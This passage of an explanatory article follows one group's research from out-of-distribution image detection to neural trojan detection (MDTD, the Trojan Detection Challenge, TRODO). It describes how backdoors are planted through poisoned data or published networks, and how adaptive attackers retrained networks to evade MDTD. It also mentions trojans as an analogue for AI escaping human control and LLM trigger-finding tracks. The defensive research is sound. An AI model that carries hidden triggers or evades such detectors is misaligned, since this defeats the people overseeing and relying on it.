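The method's success depends heavily on the choice of outliers. In August 2018, the group trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with a dustbin class, one using SVHN house numbers as outliers and the other using CIFAR-100. The first rejected 99.94% of house numbers but only 3.82% of CIFAR-100 images, 0.55% of TinyImageNet and none of LSUN. The second rejected at least 65% of every set.

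To predict this, the group ran each candidate set through a plain CNN and plotted a histogram of the classes it assigned. The CNN put most images of house numbers into five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly. An even spread suggested that the outliers lay near all the known classes.

A histogram has to be judged by eye, and it does not show whether the outliers surround a class or sit in one spot beside it. In October 2019, Abbasi and colleagues replaced the histogram with three measures. The group calls an outlier set protective if it closely covers all the known classes in the network's feature space.

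**Softmax-based entropy (SE)** turns the histogram into a number:

SE = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

where p_k is the share of outliers that the plain CNN assigns to class k. If the outliers spread evenly over ten classes, SE is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten classes. If they spread evenly over only five, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. If they all go into one class, it is zero.

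**Coverage ratio (CR)** measures how much of the training data the outliers reach. For each outlier, the group finds the k nearest training images in feature space, with k = 4 in the experiments. CR is the share of training images that appear on at least one outlier's list:

CR = (training images on at least one list) / N

where N is the number of training images. For example, 10,000 outliers produce 40,000 list entries. If those entries include only 1,500 different images out of 10,000, CR is 15%.

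**Coverage distance (CD)** is the average distance from the outliers to the images on their lists:

CD = (sum of all listed distances) / (k × M)

where M is the number of outliers.

The group picks the set with the highest SE and CR and uses CD only to decide between close candidates. The distances in the slides by Abbasi and colleagues show why CD alone would be a poor guide. For CIFAR-10, the two nearest sets were random noise (2.23) and SVHN (2.39), which the group identified as the least protective. CIFAR-100, the most protective set, was farther away (2.49).

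All three measures need only one trained plain CNN. The alternative is to train a separate augmented CNN on every candidate set and see which works best, which soon takes a lot of computation.

### Do the measures pick the right outliers?

The group did train those separate networks to check the measures on two image tasks and one audio task. The audio task, Urban-Sound, has ten classes of city sounds, and its candidate outlier sets included spoken commands and other environmental sounds. The table compares the sets that the measures ranked lowest and highest among the non-synthetic ones.

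| Task | Least protective set | Outliers rejected | Most protective set | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ISUN (scenes) | 47.23% | CIFAR-100 | 99.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 21.41% | CIFAR-100 | 85.10% |
| Urban-Sound | Spoken commands | 26.07% | Environmental sounds | 55.40% |

The differences are large and all in the predicted direction. Each score is an average over every outlier set, including the one used for training, which makes the weaker networks look better than they are. The CIFAR-10 test has six sets, so a network that rejected only its own training set would still score about 17%. The network with the SVHN-trained dustbin scored 21.41%, so it caught very few images from the other five sets.

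Results on sound were weaker. Even the better dustbin missed nearly half of the outliers, and it rejected 12.02% of genuine city sounds. Accuracy fell from 67.27% to 63.13%, but wrong answers also fell, from 32.73% to 24.85%.

The measures are better at identifying a bad set than at ranking the good ones. The group also used the candidate sets to train ordinary CNNs to give low confidence on outliers, then measured AUROC, the probability that such a network ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random known image. On CIFAR-10, training with TinyImageNet gave the best average AUROC, 93.89%, ahead of 93.03% for CIFAR-100, the most protective set according to the measures. CIFAR-100 had the best result when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, with 26.13% of outliers getting through, compared with 34.44% for TinyImageNet.

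The 2019 paper makes a narrower claim about adversarial examples than the 2018 papers did. Abbasi and colleagues tested 5,000 black-box FGS images at different values of ε. As ε increased, the errors of the networks with protective dustbins approached zero, while those of the plain CNNs rose. The coverage distances suggest that the dustbin networks improved because stronger FGS changes push images farther from the training data, and rejections begin at about the distance where the protective outliers lie. An attack that makes a smaller, better-aimed change could therefore stay within that distance. The experiment supports treating crude, visibly noisy attacks as outliers, but it gives little evidence that the dustbin would catch subtle ones.

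### Low confidence or an extra class?

Other researchers were working on outlier training at the same time. The closest parallel came partly from Rajabi's own university. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real outliers without adding a class; Dietterich was at Oregon State. Their method trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an outlier. The quantity to minimize is:

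−ln f_y(x) + λ · H(U; f(x′))

The first term is the usual loss on a known image x with true class y, where f gives the network's probabilities. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier x′, such as 10% each for ten classes. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. At test time, a threshold on confidence separates outliers from known images.

The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a collection of 80 million small web images, with the CIFAR images removed. At a threshold that caught 95% of unseen outliers, the share of known images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result counts against an argument in the August 2018 paper. The group had found that a similar method with synthetic outliers failed to train on CIFAR-100, and blamed the even spread, which gives each class a probability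 close to zero when there are many classes. Outlier Exposure used the same even spread and worked with 100, 200 and 365 classes.

The two groups also disagreed about which outliers to use. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that real and diverse data is enough, without carefully selecting images close to the known classes. Rajabi and her co-authors replied in 2019 that pooling a huge number of outlier sets would unbalance the training data and make training infeasible. This is a weak objection to Outlier Exposure, which needed only a small fraction of the 80 million images. Selection matters more when choosing among a few narrow datasets, as in the SVHN example.

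*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to prefer an extra class when the outliers lie close to the known data. Far from the data, a typical network's scores grow in proportion to distance. If two classes have scores of 2t and t at distance t, the first has a probability of about 73% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. Training for low confidence near the data does not prevent high confidence farther away. With an extra class, the reject option can have the fastest-growing score.

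They tested this on two clusters of points in a plane. When the training outliers lay just around the clusters, the low-confidence network was highly confident about many distant points, while the network with a reject class rejected them. When the training outliers covered the whole area, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. They could not guarantee the result in theory. The argument about distance also does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values have limits. They note that Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class with synthetic outliers and found it worse than low-confidence training.

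There is little sign that the group's work shaped this debate. Vernekar and colleagues recommend nearly the same design but do not cite it, and the related-work section of the Outlier Exposure paper does not mention it. This may be partly because of how the work was published. The dblp bibliography lists the August 2018 paper by Abbasi and colleagues, which has the fullest experiments, as a preprint. Sources also disagree about which paper appeared at the 2018 workshop. The group's code page, *OOD training for robustness*, gives the February paper's title, while the 2019 paper's reference list gives the April paper's.

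The extra class was not new either. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, describe it as fairly common before neural networks. They also report a limit of outlier training that is relevant to both approaches. Outlier Exposure's creators got it to work on TinyImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels but not on the full ImageNet task at 224 × 224. Rajabi and her co-authors tested the augmented CNN on images no larger than 32 × 32.

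## How did this work lead to research on trojans?

Rajabi's career is the main link between the early detectors and trojan research. In 2021 Rajabi moved to a security lab at the University of Washington and began working on neural trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network. Rajabi's main trojan detector tests an input by altering it slightly, as the last detector from Oregon State did, but the paper on it does not cite the earlier work.

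### Perturbations as a probe

The specialists ensemble and the augmented CNN both require new training. In November 2020, Rajabi and Bobba tried to protect a trained network without changing it. Their detector adds learned perturbations to an image and checks whether the network's outputs change as they would for a real member of the class.

The adversarial profile of class i contains one perturbation, δ_ij, for every other class j, so ten classes need 90 perturbations in total. Adding δ_ij to an image of class i should make the network label the image j, but adding it to an image of any other class should not.

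To learn each perturbation, Rajabi and Bobba extended the C&W attack from one image to a batch:

δ_ij = the δ that minimizes Σ_t max( max_{k≠j} F(x_t′)_k − F(x_t′)_j , −κ )

Here x_t′ is the perturbed version of image t, and F(x_t′)_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Each term falls as class j's margin over the most probable other class grows, until the margin reaches κ. Rajabi and Bobba used 100 images per class and kept a perturbation if it fooled the network on at least 90% of them. To keep every pixel in the valid range, they converted the pixel values with arctanh, added δ, and converted them back.

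Under this formula, δ_ij may also work on other classes, so Rajabi and Bobba measure two rates. The intra-class rate, p_ij, is the share of class i images that δ_ij turns into j. The inter-class rate, e_ij, is the share of images from other classes that it turns into j. The perturbation's weight is p_ij − e_ij. For example, the perturbation from 0 to 8 works on 93% of zeros and 10% of other digits, so its weight is 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83. The one from 5 to 4 works on 88.5% of fives but also on 71% of other digits, so its weight is only 0.175.

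When the network labels an image as class i, the detector applies that class's profile and computes a weighted score:

score = Σ_j (p_ij − e_ij) · I_j / Σ_j (p_ij − e_ij)

I_j is 1 if δ_ij moves the image to class j and 0 otherwise. A real zero should score close to 1. A photograph that the network mistakes for a zero lacks a zero's features, so the perturbations should work less reliably and the score should be lower.

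Adversarial images are harder to detect because they have features of the wrong class, and that class's profile often works on them. However, the profiles of other classes also tend to work on them, more often than on clean images. The detector therefore also tries the profiles of K other classes, chosen at random, and scores the image higher when they fail. It accepts the image if the average of all K + 1 scores exceeds a threshold, which Rajabi and Bobba set using only clean digits.

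They tested the method only on MNIST, with 100 images per test. It detected 97% of images from SVHN and LSUN and 92% from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. It detected 65% of adversarial images made with T-FGS, 64% with I-FGS, 63% with FGS and 59% with DeepFool. With so few images, sampling error could move the adversarial figures by nearly ten points, so the differences between attacks mean little. The OOD test was also easy, since colour photographs look less like handwritten digits than the printed letters in the group's earlier tests do.

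More seriously, Rajabi and Bobba do not report how many clean digits the detector rejects, which matters because a detector that rejected everything would catch 100% of both kinds of input.

They acknowledge that the augmented CNN and feature squeezing detect more, but argue that the new method makes up for this because it needs no retraining, requires only a few clean images and handles both OOD and adversarial inputs. The augmented CNN also handles both kinds of input. The new method would also take a lot of computation with many classes, because a network with 1,000 classes would need 999,000 perturbations.

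### From image privacy to a trojan lab

Rajabi's 2021 dissertation, *Two Sides of a Coin*, covers defenses against adversarial perturbations, including the augmented CNN and adversarial profiles. It also uses perturbations to protect private photographs from automated face recognition.

*On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. Universal Ensemble Perturbation (UEP) learns one perturbation on small local networks and adds it to many photographs. k-Randomized Transparent Image Overlays (k-RTIO) uses a secret key to lay a different faint pattern over each photograph, which the owner can later remove. UEP succeeded more than 85% of the time against face recognition models and k-RTIO more than 90%. Rajabi and colleagues explain in a conference poster that because UEP reuses one perturbation, someone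 can estimate it and subtract it.

UEP and adversarial profiles both learn a single perturbation that works on many images and add it after the arctanh conversion.

Rajabi joined the University of Washington's Network Security Lab as a postdoctoral scholar in March 2021, three months before the doctorate's listed end date. The university lists Radha Poovendran as the lab's founding director. At the lab, Rajabi worked on trojans, differential privacy, and membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. In December 2022 Rajabi moved to the bank Wells Fargo but kept an adjunct position at the university.

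### How a trojan differs from an adversarial example

In a neural trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen output whenever its input contains a trigger. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the trojan. In one well-known demonstration, a network for self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a small sticker on it. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition that Rajabi helped organize, describes two ways to plant a trojan. An attacker can slip altered examples into the training data or publish a compromised network for others to download.

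To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to find a change to the input that exploits a fault left by ordinary training, whereas an attacker who plants a trojan creates the fault and already knows what triggers it.

The distinction is less clear when one perturbation works on many images. It can then act like a trigger in a network that nobody has tampered with, and researchers call this a natural backdoor. Each perturbation in an adversarial profile acts similarly for images of a single class.

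### How MDTD detects a trigger

*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) presents the Multi-Domain Trojan Detector, which is for people who use networks that others have trained. It leaves the network unchanged and tries to reject inputs that contain a trigger. The user needs some clean inputs but does not have to know what the trigger looks like or which class it makes the network predict.

MDTD relies on the distance between an input and the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. A trigger tends to outweigh everything else in an image, so changing the network's answer should take a larger perturbation. To check this, Rajabi and colleagues estimated how much random noise 200 clean and 200 trojaned images could withstand in each setting. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and between 0.308 and 0.893 for trojaned ones, depending on the trigger. Trojaned images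 had the higher average in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and trigger. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs.

The detector works in two stages. First, it searches for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the network's answer:

minimize −L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖

The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second keeps the perturbation small. A user with access to the network's weights can run this search with FGS or I-FGS, two attacks from the early papers. A user who sees only the network's outputs can use HopSkipJump, a slower attack.

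Second, MDTD compares the size of that perturbation, d, with the sizes for the clean inputs, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ. It flags the input if:

|d − μ| > α · σ, with α = √2 · erfc⁻¹(γ)

γ is the false-alarm rate that the user will tolerate, and erfc⁻¹ converts it into a cut-off on a normal distribution. A γ of 15% gives an α of about 1.44. If clean images had a mean distance of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.006, MDTD would flag distances above about 0.029 or below about 0.011.

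### What MDTD caught and missed

Rajabi and colleagues used five image datasets and six triggers, including a white square, a picture of a coffee mug and a faint Hello Kitty image. They set MDTD's threshold using 500 clean images. The table compares MDTD's I-FGS version with two other detectors. STRIP blends an input with 20 clean images and flags it if at least ten of the blends get the same label. The DCT detector checks the image for unusual frequencies. Each cell gives the range over the six triggers, in percent.

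| Dataset | MDTD: detected | MDTD: false alarms | STRIP: detected | STRIP: false alarms | DCT: detected | DCT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8–100 | 3.2–6 | 95.8–100 | 8.2–9.8 | 87.2–100 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9–100 | 13–17 | 93–99.9 | 26.4–29.8 | 95.2–100 | 44.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 66.1–100 | 8.8–18.8 | 84.9–99.8 | 32.2–39 | 59–99.2 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 88.6–100 | 10.2–17.4 | 67.5–99.7 | 12.6–41.6 | 100 | 0.2 |
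| Flower102 | 4.4–100 | 13–15 | 28.7–78.8 | 0.4–1.2 | 100 | 100 |

MDTD was the most consistent of the three, although outside CIFAR-100 it usually rejected more than one clean image in ten. Its worst result, 4.4%, was for the white square trigger on Flower102. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers among the clean images make this trigger hard to distinguish.

They summarize each result with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs accepted. They write that MDTD had the highest score in almost all cases. It scored highest in 20 of the 30 image cases, counting the best of its three versions each time. The DCT detector scored highest in every SVHN case, but it needs the whole training set. The other two baselines, spectral signatures and activation clustering, scored poorly, but they are methods for cleaning training data, so that comparison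 is less informative.

MDTD also works on other kinds of data. On four datasets of graphs, such as molecules and the call structure of computer programs, the I-FGS version detected at least 96% of trojaned inputs, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 13%. On spoken commands, it had false-alarm rates of 20–22%, above the 15% the user had asked for.

Rajabi's CV lists a minimum success rate of 85% for detecting trojans in text, images and audio. The published results are less uniform, and the paper leaves trigger detection in text summarization as an open problem.

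### When the attacker knows about MDTD

Rajabi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how MDTD works and retrain the trojaned network to disguise the distances. They found that attackers could weaken detection only by making the network less accurate or the trojan less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the strongest retraining to move clean images away from the boundary lowered MDTD's F1 scores to between 0.42 and 0.85, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from about 81% to between 27% and 40%, which a user would probably notice.

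The same experiments include ways to evade the detector with smaller drawbacks. Milder retraining reduced the score for the Hello Kitty trigger from 0.91 to 0.74 and lowered accuracy by only about one point. For one audio trigger, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy, which Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge as an exception. An attack that moved trojaned images closer to the boundary reduced the score for the white square to 0.16, while the trojan still worked 71% of the time. They consider this attack impractical because the trojan fails more often, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept the lower success rate.

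### The Trojan Detection Challenge

MDTD examines inputs, whereas participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS conference had to determine whether a network contained a trojan. The conference page, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* by Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists Rajabi and Poovendran among the 11 organizers. Mazeika and Hendrycks had earlier created Outlier Exposure, the main alternative to the augmented CNN.

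The competition had a $50,000 prize pool, and 70 teams submitted entries. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report the results of its main tasks:

- **Detection:** Teams had to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The winner reached an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with 73.7% for the best baseline.
- **Target label:** Teams had to work out which class the trigger produces. The winner was right for 98.6% of networks, compared with 55.7% for the best baseline.
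- **Trigger synthesis:** Teams had to find the trigger's location and shape. The winner's overlap with the true trigger was only 28.4%, though the best baseline managed 6.6%.

Competitors in another track had to create trojans that were hard to detect, but the best detectors in the final round still found them with an AUROC of 100%.

The organizers had a longer-term reason for studying trojans, which they considered the closest existing analogue to a future AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control. Rajabi's CV also lists a role as organizer of the 2023 edition, which moved to large language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes one track for finding the triggers for thousands of trojans in one model and another for getting a model to produce behaviour that its training was meant to prevent.

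Researchers have continued to use the 2022 data. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports better results than all 39 challenge submissions in its comparison.

### What carried over from the early work?

Rajabi is the first author of both *Adversarial Profiles* and *MDTD*. Both detectors protect a network that is already trained, need only clean samples for setup, and use an attack as a measuring tool.

The citations show no link between this work and the research on trojans. MDTD has 67 references but does not cite the four joint papers, *Adversarial Profiles* or the dissertation, and none of the early co-authors worked on it. On a personal website, Rajabi describes the doctoral project as focused on image privacy and lists backdoor defences under the postdoctoral work, without connecting the two.

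Years of work with adversarial attacks probably made it easier for Rajabi to think of using them to measure distance. But MDTD had a closer precedent in STRIP, which tested in 2019 whether an input keeps its label when altered. MDTD also looks for labels that are unusually hard to change, which is nearly the opposite of the disagreement between networks that the specialists ensemble looks for.

### Out-of-distribution images as a test for trojans

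Other researchers later combined OOD images and adversarial perturbations to find trojaned networks. At NeurIPS in 2024, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues presented a scanner called TRODO in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They argue that planting a trojan distorts the network's decision boundary and creates "blind spots", where the network misclassifies OOD images as in-distribution.

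TRODO looks for these regions by perturbing OOD images to raise the network's confidence. Its signature is the average increase:

S = average of [confidence(x*) − confidence(x)]

where x is an OOD image and x* is its perturbed version. If the perturbation raises average confidence from 20% to 45% in a clean network and from 20% to 85% in a suspect one, the signatures are 0.25 and 0.65. TRODO labels a network trojaned if its signature exceeds a threshold calculated from a clean network.

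With a few clean training images, TRODO classified 90.7% of networks correctly on average when every trigger led to one target class, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. Without any training images, TRODO's accuracy was 79.4%. On TrojAI, a benchmark from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, an earlier scanner called K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO in three of six rounds.

The choice of outliers mattered, as it had for the augmented CNN. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy with STL-10, a set of similar photographs, but 78.7% with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They explain that outliers close to the known classes are easier to push into a blind spot. In the early papers, nearby outliers were instead meant to teach the network where its known classes end.

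TRODO also assumes that a clean network's confidence on an OOD image is about 1/K for K classes, or 10% for ten classes. Abbasi and Gagné measured far higher average confidence in 2018. TRODO distorts its outliers heavily, which may lower confidence, but the assumption is doubtful for ordinary OOD images. The TRODO paper's main text cites Outlier Exposure but none of the work by Rajabi's group.

More recent detectors use related probes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) compares a suspect network with others on test sets that include adversarial images. *DetectViT* (2026) performs the same task as MDTD for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, by looking for discrepancies between their attention heads.

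*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents the method most similar to adversarial profiles. It uses an unmodified model that matches images with text, records how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general phrases, and tests whether the pattern is stable under slight blurring or shifting. Unlike Rajabi and Bobba, Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a small detector on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on one attack reached AUROCs of 90–98% on four others. Against attacks designed with the detector in mind, the average AUROC fell to 79.3%.
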